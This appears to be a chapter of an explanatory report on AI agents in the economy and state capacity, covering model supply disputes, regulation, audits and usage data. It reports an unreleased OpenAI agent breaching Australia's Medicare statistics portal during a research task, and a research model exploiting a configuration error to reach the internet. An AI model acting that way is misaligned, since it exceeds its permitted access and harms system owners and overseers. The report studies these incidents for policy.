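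Privacy is a fair concern with any software that can see a customer's account. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) reports on a proposed class action, filed on 27 November, which alleges that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of pages people visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. The claim covers people who weren't using the assistant at the time. No court has ruled on it.

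Amazon may want other retailers to allow some of the access it refuses to agents. etailment's *Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (2026) describes plans for a database called World Product Graph, which would combine manufacturers' information with data that Amazon's crawler collects from other shops' websites. The article is a second-hand account of an internal draft, and it isn't clear whether Amazon will go ahead. Reading product pages is less intrusive than placing orders in a customer's account, but a retailer whose prices end up in the database might still want the same right to refuse access that Amazon claims for itself.

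Much of the dispute is about whether an agent is the customer's tool or a separate business between the customer and the shop. Those who compare agents to delivery apps assume the agent is a business, while the Ninth Circuit treated it as a tool, at least under the hacking laws. Muse and Comet have features of both, since each acts on one person's instructions but belongs to a company with its own plans.

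Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites can turn any preference into a legal barrier, people could break the law by visiting a page whose terms they haven't read. But websites do need to keep out attackers, though they also tend to claim more control than they need. Security concerns are a good reason to make agents identify themselves, use limited credentials and accept a cap on orders, but a weaker reason to refuse an agent that already does all three.

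### When the model's supplier withdraws

A seller that refuses an agent blocks it only from that seller's shop, but if the company that supplies the agent's model withdraws it, the agent stops working everywhere until someone replaces the model.

Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, offered its customers models from OpenAI and other suppliers. SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI business, agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. Shah and Kalia (2026) report that OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership.

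OpenAI used that right on 28 August. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave developers about 11 weeks, the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI said it did so because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, given that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (IDC, 2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon.

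Cursor would have lost access to OpenAI's future models, including Astra. IDC notes that developers could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

OpenAI never cut off access. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains the GPT-6 family, including Astra. bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies haven't published the details or the price, so customers can't tell what might cause another dispute.

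Cursor's customers had three months of uncertainty but no interruption. A supplier can also stop a model much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would therefore have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that led to it to 2 September.

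OpenAI mentions resuming only its own training and internal use, so the pause isn't evidence that customers' agents stopped working. But it shows how quickly a supplier may act when it finds a safety problem. If a similar pause affected customers, an agent could stop halfway through buying the pump, leaving the building company with a paid order and nobody to install it. A regulator could cause the same problem by ordering a supplier to stop selling a model.

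A company can protect itself by keeping a second model ready, but the replacement may behave differently. A harness built around one model can make another perform worse, so the company should test the agent on both before it needs to switch. It also needs to record each unfinished order outside the model, so that a person or the replacement model can see what the agent has already bought.

### Hiring the fitter

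An agent with no robot can still get a pump fitted by paying someone to do it. On RentAHuman, a marketplace where software agents can hire people, the agent only has to send messages and pay.

In Mehta's study from February 2026, 99 of the 303 postings, or about 33%, came through automated channels. If the 303 were a random sample of the site's postings, the true share would probably lie between 27% and 38%, but they may not be.

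The true number of postings by agents could be higher or lower than 99. A person can write a job advert and have a simple script post it with an API key, and an agent that fills in the website's form through a browser would look like a person.

A posted job may never get done, so a study showing that agents buy physical work would have to follow each posting until someone accepted it, did the work and got paid. It would also need to record who decided to post the job and who checked the result. If people carried out any of the fraudulent tasks Mehta found, a simple count of completed jobs would include those too.

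Hiring someone to fit a pump is harder for an AI agent than hiring someone to run a simple errand. The agent has to check that the fitter is qualified and insured, and the building company has to let a stranger into the plant room. The fitter may not know that software is giving the instructions, or whom to call if they seem dangerous. The agent might release the payment after receiving a photograph of the fitted pump, but a photograph wouldn't show whether the pump runs backwards.

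## What states must be able to do

A building inspector could check whether the pump runs backwards, but only if the city employs one, someone tells her about the job, and the law lets her into the plant room. Checks like this depend on state capacity, the ability to carry out decisions as well as make them, and a government with many rules may still have very little of it.

### Deciding and carrying out

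The idea draws heavily on the sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 essay *The autonomous power of the state*, which distinguishes despotic power, the power to decide without negotiating with the rest of society, from infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions across a territory. An eighteenth-century king could jail a critic on a whim but had no way to tax every farmer's income. Mann's examples of what modern states can do, quoted in the university course notes *Week 2*, include taxing income at source, recalling information about almost anyone and enforcing their will "within the day" almost anywhere they govern.

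Researchers measure infrastructural power by counting a government's resources, mapping how far its reach extends, or looking for its effects on society. A ministry with 200 AI specialists in the capital would do well on the first measure but badly on the second if none of them ever visited a power station.

Setting or shortening a legal deadline doesn't give an agency the staff to meet it. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has 30 days by law to assess a suspected serious data breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors found the agency had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in time between July 2019 and June 2025. Privacy incidents had meanwhile tripled in four years, from 3,646 to 11,413.

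Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty over AI infrastructure. A country may have jurisdiction over a data centre and still depend on foreigners to see what the centre is doing or change how it runs.

More state capacity isn't always better for citizens. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) argues that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime. An agency that can read every AI agent's logs to investigate accidents could also read them to find critics of the government.

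AI systems that act call on at least five state functions:

| Function | Staff | Data | Legal powers | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting and building | Grid engineers and planners | Line capacities and genuine project plans | Approve, refuse and set deadlines | Queues grow faster than anyone can study them |
| Setting technical rules | Specialists who can design a test | Failure records and test results | Make standards binding | A duty falls due before anyone has written the standard |
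| Inspecting | Inspectors and auditors | Logs, video and access to the system | Enter, demand records and suspend | Officials see only what a company shows them |
| Responding to failures | People on call at any hour | Prompt notices and current contacts | Require reports and order a shutdown | News arrives late or at the wrong desk |
| Using AI in public services | Caseworkers who can overrule the software | Accurate personal records | Use the data, correct errors and compensate | Wrong decisions go out faster than staff can fix them |

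### Faster permits, and the Genesis Mission

A state that can't study grid requests quickly may stop approving them, as the Texas pause showed. The US Department of Energy hopes AI can speed up the studies. On 22 July 2026 it announced 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in research. According to POWER, several concern running the grid.

Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, says grid operators examine only a handful of the billions of situations they might face. His teams have trained models on voltages, power and frequency instead of text, to estimate how the grid will behave without solving each case from scratch. He says studies for connecting data centres, which now take months or years, could run "literally in minutes", with speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

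A thousandfold speed-up would cut a month of calculation to about 43 minutes, but calculation is only part of a connection study. Suppose calculation takes one month of a 12-month study, and engineers spend the other 11 collecting data, waiting for earlier projects and negotiating who pays for a new line. Hamann's model would shorten the wait only to about 11 months, because the remaining work depends on staff and procedures.

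In this programme the state both builds AI and uses it. Los Alamos National Laboratory is working with Siemens Energy, the University of Virginia and Orlando's city-owned utility on software that suggests which power lines to switch in or out to relieve congestion. The software will rank the safe options by risk, but it will remain in advisory mode because an operator will review each recommendation before acting.

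The published figures describe awards and commitments, not results such as a shorter average wait for a connection, or less congestion in Orlando after operators began taking the software's advice. The administration says the whole mission has more than $5 billion in commitments across more than 15 agencies, so dividing that sum by 278 wouldn't give the value of a typical project. Nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an idea merits more money. The Siemens project should produce an open-source prototype that engineers can compare with conventional methods.

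### Europe's rules for critical infrastructure

The cyber security agencies' guidance on AI in operational technology is only advice, but the European Union has passed a law, the AI Act of 2024, that classes some uses of AI as high-risk. These include use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that monitors water pressure for signs of danger is an example.

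The developer of such a program has to manage its risks, keep logs, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. For critical infrastructure, the developer generally assesses its own compliance, so the program can go on sale without an outside inspector's approval.

The Act is unclear about which AI systems count as "safety components". Its introductory text describes these as components that protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A water supply needs the system that runs its pumps, so an AI system doing that job might not count, although it could cause more damage than a faulty pressure alarm. However, the Act's formal definition includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so it could cover the same system. A water company would need an official who understands both pumps and software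 to tell it which reading applies.

Duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were originally set to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original 2 August deadline.

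The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, but an engineer whose program misses one burst pipe in 100 can't tell from this wording whether it complies. Someone has to decide how to test the program and what score is good enough, and Europe had the legal power to impose the requirement before it had finished this work.

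The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind most agents. The Commission itself has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission can already examine an AI model, but testing the model alone wouldn't reveal that a contractor had given it an administrator's login. The duties for finished high-risk systems, such as a model with a harness and a connection to the water supply, don't start until December 2027.

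### Licensing driverless cars in California and Texas

In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars with a person on board, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public. It needs further approval from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Officials can therefore ask for evidence at each stage before allowing the next.

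Texas long required no special permit for driverless vehicles, and a 2017 state law stopped its cities from adding their own rules. Since May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation to run a commercial driverless service. It gets this largely by certifying that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails. The Texas DMV can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

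California's system needs more expert staff before a launch. Texas's system relies more on information after the launch, because officials can't act on a danger they haven't heard about. But an accident in San Francisco showed that California depends on that information too.

In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The driverless car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The DMV said Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The DMV had all the legal power it needed, but the best evidence was on Cruise's computers.

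### Audits by promise and by law

AI developers present the same difficulty on a larger scale, because most of what an inspector would want to see happens on their own servers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

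Illinois will legally require audits of large AI developers from 2028. The Accord could produce an audit sooner, but a signatory could drop its auditor after an unwelcome report. An Illinois audit should be harder to avoid, provided the state has people who can tell whether an audit is thorough.

An auditor's ability to detect violations depends largely on what they are allowed to see. They would learn little from a company's safety policy about an agent that had broken it. They might find the violation by sampling the agent's logs, but could easily miss one bad run among millions.

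### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had to search its own logs to discover that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals on health spending. The agent was an unreleased model that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of the timeline from government emails and text messages.

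| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal. It was already early on 19 June in eastern Australia. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours later. |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline. |
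| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry. |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review. |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of correspondence. |

The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It also read parts of the site's program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the government server. OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal records or credentials. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among the items retrieved but doesn't explain the discrepancy,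 so it is unclear whether the agent accessed them.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice it and at least 29 more to email the government, which took another nine to tell the Prime Minister's office. A law requiring notice within two days of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 27 days, to 66.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". At the inquiry, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the company should have given notice even with partial information. OpenAI has since begun monitoring training runs in real time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed it to tell the New South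 Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, but it suggests that better monitoring by developers could save more time than a shorter deadline.

The government had little chance of finding the incident by itself. Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs to search about 50 petabytes of its records for similar cases. To run the same search, a regulator would need access to those records as well as a similar budget.

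Services Australia could have been better prepared for the email, though. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office judged the agency's handling of cyber incidents only partly effective. In May 2026, a month before the breach, the government ordered its agencies to fix long-neglected security basics, as iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The portal was an old system, and staff took it offline five and a half days after the email arrived. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about ten hours. If he is right, a hostile agent could have entered and left the portal many times before staff closed it.

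The email also didn't reach everyone who should have seen it. Australia had opened its AI Safety Institute earlier in 2026, but Services Australia had no routine for contacting the institute's specialists. It hadn't done so by 19 September, when a minister's adviser asked whether the institute was involved.

Australia also chose fewer rules. In 2025 the government dropped plans for ten mandatory guardrails on AI. It also scrapped a promised advisory body after spending almost A$200,000 searching for experts, according to Region (2026).

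### What the Australian review changed

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published the rapid review's recommendations but not its findings. The public therefore has to work out what went wrong from testimony and the released emails.

The review's recommendations were more tentative than headlines suggested. It recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time, and that officials explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Albanese went further and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator with the power to impose large penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so as of December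 2026 Australia still relied on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues that AI companies should face criminal liability because they are too rich for fines to deter them. But OpenAI found this incident by choosing to look for it. A law that punished companies for what they found, but not for failing to search, would give them a reason to search less. The review suggests protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, which would partly address this problem. Requiring companies to keep and check logs would also help, since failing to look would then break the law.

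Existing powers can also go unused. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### When the state automates its own decisions

Services Australia's predecessor had already learned how much damage automation can do in a public service. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The scheme's software, which did not use AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights.

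If a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, the software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the agency would leave it to her to prove otherwise. A federal court later found that the government had claimed debts from about 433,000 people in this way, without a proper legal basis.

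The agency had too little data to do the job, since a yearly total can't show when someone earned the money. It had also removed much of the checking its staff used to do. A better model would not have fixed either problem. IDM reports that Services Australia still hasn't fully carried out the data-matching recommendations of the royal commission into the scheme and has published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols.

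Agents could repeat the problem on a larger scale even with a low error rate. If staff decide 1,000 claims a day and get 1% wrong, they make ten bad decisions a day. An agent with the same error rate that decides 100,000 claims a day makes 1,000. If one caseworker can correct five decisions a day, the agency would need 200 caseworkers for corrections instead of two, and it probably won't have hired them if it bought the agent to save on staff.

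### Does capacity speed deployment or slow it?

Some people argue that capable states speed up AI deployment because they can approve projects, settle disputes and give the public reasons to trust a new system. Others expect AI to spread faster in weak states, where nothing stops it.

California gives some support to the first view. Its permits are stricter than those in Texas, yet by late 2025 Waymo had several times as many driverless cars in the San Francisco Bay Area as in Austin. Waymo is a Californian company and had tested there for years, so the permits may not have helped it, but they didn't keep it out. California's capacity to regulate also let it take Cruise's driverless cars off the road within a month of the accident.

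Tesla began carrying passengers in Texas in June 2025 with a company monitor in the passenger seat and nobody at the wheel, while in California it still needed a driver. This is evidence that light rules can bring an earlier start, but it doesn't support the second view, because Texas isn't a weak state. It chose to have light rules for cars, and its pause on data centres shows that it can stop an industry.

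A poor state can have enough capacity for a specific task, as Rwanda did for drone delivery. The US company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by autonomous drone in 2016, years before it had full approval as an air carrier in the United States. The Rwandan government cleared the airspace, organised the hospitals and paid for the deliveries, so this was not simply a case of a company meeting no obstacles.

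The second view works better for software. OpenAI's agent needed no Australian permit, road or power line to create a file on an Australian server, and a country with a weaker government would have been just as easy to reach. Physical systems depend far more on their surroundings. Few companies would build a data centre in a country with daily power cuts, even if there were no legal obstacle.

Comparing countries is also difficult because weak states record fewer failures. Services Australia took more than a day to open OpenAI's email, but it then checked the claim and found the weakness. If another country received a similar email in an inbox that nobody read, its official count of AI incidents would stay at zero.

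## What existing data show about agents in action

Ordinary agent activity is as poorly recorded as incidents. Nobody keeps a worldwide count of the bookings agents change or the setpoints they adjust, so researchers rely on public lists of tools, AI companies' logs, tests, surveys and reports of accidents.

If an airline publishes a tool that lets agents change bookings, the number of published tools rises by one. Each installation adds one to the number of downloads, and each use by an agent adds one to the number of calls. None of these counts measures how many passengers ended up on the right flight, and finding that out would require checking the airline's records.

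### Tools that developers publish and install

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted tools and downloads. Stein searched GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to agents). Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were genuine servers with clearly described tools. They offered 177,436 tools, published from November 2024 to February 2026.

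A language model sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of tools published | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for concert tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
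| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but developers mostly install tools that act. The share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds were 14% of published tools but had reached half of all downloads by February 2026.

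The number of published tools is a poor guide to use because a developer can have an agent write one, publish it with little effort and never use it. The number of tools rose from 4,888 to about 177,000 in 13 months, while the share of new servers with signs of AI-written code rose from 6% to 62%. Registered companies published less than 5% of the tools, but their servers accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

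Downloads are closer to use, but automated installations can inflate them, as with MCP's software kits. One installation may also lead to thousands of calls or none. Stein cautions that the download figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures also cover only about a fifth of the servers, because the rest didn't match any download records.

The 65% figure also depends on the assumption that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a developer installs one server with 20 tools for controlling a browser and another with two tools for reading a database. That counts as 22 tool downloads, 91% of them for action, even if the agent only reads the database. The share of agents' tool calls that take action could therefore be well below 65%, or above it.

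Tools for industrial work, logistics, healthcare, public safety and a few other fields together made up 5% of published tools and less than 1% of downloads. These figures are consistent with the slow progress in plants and power grids, but they are weak evidence of it because a company that connects an agent to a power station is unlikely to publish the connection on GitHub.

Public tools are more useful as an early sign of what developers are preparing for than as a measure of what agents actually do. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Developers are building ways for agents to spend money, though most of those servers may never have been used to buy anything.

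### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines tool calls rather than installations, using a random sample of 998,481 calls from late 2025 and early 2026 made by other companies' software running on Claude. Anthropic had Claude estimate the sector, risk and degree of human involvement for each call.

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance, online shopping and other sectors each accounted for no more than a few per cent. In Stein's data, servers for software and IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, partly because the download records come from registries that programmers use. On Smithery, which records some actual use, the share was 80%.

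Stein also compares several platforms by occupation. Computing and mathematical work made up 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, but 30% of queries to Perplexity's Comet. These occupations employ about 1.8% of the world's workforce, so they are heavily overrepresented in agent use on all of these platforms.

Coding's share also looks larger because Anthropic counts calls rather than tasks. If each coding task took 100 calls and every other task took 10, coding could make up half of all calls but only one in 11 tasks.

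About 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in this sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The true level of human involvement is probably lower, because Anthropic's researchers checked the labels and found that Claude sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one. However, some customers may have human reviewers further along in their own software, where Anthropic can't see them.

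A few groups of calls related to the physical world. In one, agents made calls to move containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Claude rated these calls 4.8 out of 10 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. The low autonomy score suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. But Anthropic can't tell whether a robot moved anything, because a call to a simulator can look the same as a call to a real machine. The company also believes that many of the riskiest calls, such as those for stealing login credentials, came from security tests.

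Only records from the system that received an agent's call can show whether the call changed anything. A bank knows whether a trade went through and an airline knows whether a booking changed, but they may not know that an agent was responsible.

### How long agents run and who steps in

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. By the time Anthropic published the study in February, that threshold had fallen to about 42 minutes.

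Turn length rose smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. That is plausible, but other things also affect turn length. A faster model finishes sooner, and one that splits a job among several copies of itself can do more work in a shorter turn. The number of Claude Code users also doubled between January and mid-February, so the later data came from a different mix of people.

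People gave Claude more freedom as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

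The figures are consistent with that, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks. And an interruption may come after the agent has already done something that can't be undone.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. On the public service, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks involved a person, compared with 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This is probably partly because approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Companies and developers in a survey that Stein cites were stricter, and 68% typically let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

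Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake. These data don't establish that Claude stopped at the right moments, and in QuEra's lab it sometimes stopped when nobody was there to answer.

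Anthropic argues against any rule that people must approve every action, saying it would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells the agent, so it benefits if customers can let it run without approving each action. The cyber security agencies' guidance asks for human approval only of high-impact actions, so their disagreement with Anthropic is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from programming, where results are unusually easy to test. It says the shift from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

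A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It puts average use at 20 hours a week. This includes time people spend reading, typing and correcting, so it doesn't measure how long the agent works alone.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The length of a turn is a poor guide to how much an agent gets done. In 42 minutes, an agent might finish work that would take a person a day, or it might keep repeating the same failed command. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, instead measures the difficulty of the work. Its 50% time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

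The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing people.
2. An agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

A curve of this kind can be written as

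*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, 80% of those that take 4 hours, and 94% of those that take 1 hour. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes or less.

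A 50% success rate is a sensible place to measure an agent's limit, because tasks that the agent almost always passes or fails give little information about where that limit lies. It is still a low standard for most jobs. An airline, for example, could not use an assistant that rebooked half its passengers on the wrong day.

A time horizon of 16 hours uses the time a human would need as a measure of a task's difficulty. The agent itself may finish in 20 minutes. Zhu and Cai therefore warn against taking the figure to mean that people can safely leave the agent alone for 16 hours.

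### Why values above 16 hours were unreliable

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it passes to measure what the agent can do. By 2026 the best models passed so many of the long tasks that METR marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had.

If the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and an agent completes 70% of them, the curve will cross 50% somewhere above 16 hours, where there are no tasks to constrain it. The time horizon is about 37 hours if *b* is 1 and about 66 hours if *b* is 0.6, although both curves give the same success rate at 16 hours.

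The real estimates were nearly as uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20. METR also said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A later correction to METR's statistical model lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less (METR, 2026).

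The long-term trend is more reliable than any single value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In November 2026 METR published a new version of its tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

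The models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics had long complained that METR's tasks were too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that software could score all the original tasks automatically, that none involved working with other agents, and that few had penalties for mistakes. METR had listed these limitations itself, and they matter a great deal for infrastructure, where an agent may not get a second attempt.

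### From tests to office work

The figures OpenAI has published on its own researchers' use of agents are much lower than METR's. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

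Fitting a curve like METR's to these two October results, placed at three and six hours, gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.4 hours and 80% success on tasks of about 17 minutes. The second figure is close to the 16 minutes that the writer Ramez Naam calculates from OpenAI's data, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). But 17 minutes is far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data, so this estimate has the same weakness as METR's values above 16 hours.

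Naam puts the 80% figure at about nine minutes for work inside Google. He argues that forecasts based on METR's tests overestimate what agents can do in real research, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Part of that gap comes from how each organisation measures human time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the difference were tenfold at OpenAI, the factor of 33 would shrink to about three. Naam is probably right that agents find office work harder than the tests, but his figures may exaggerate the difference.

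OpenAI's percentages could also be too low or too high. A researcher may step in when the agent would have recovered by itself, which lowers its score. But OpenAI says that work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, so some of the tasks counted as successes may not have been. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

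Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence than either set of figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The staff estimate and METR's figure measure different things, and employees could work much faster while the company still waited for experiments to finish. But people often misjudge how long a job would have taken them without AI, so the staff estimate is better treated as a sign of enthusiasm than as a measurement.

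### Two surveys of companies

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In July, 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, up from 18% eight months before. These figures don't conflict, because the first measures the scaling of agents at large companies and the second measures AI use among US firms in general.

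The Census Bureau asks employers of all sizes about any use of AI, so a dentist who uses a chatbot to write appointment reminders counts as much as a bank with 50,000 staff. McKinsey's 40% figure covers only very large companies, and only agents that those companies are extending across the business.

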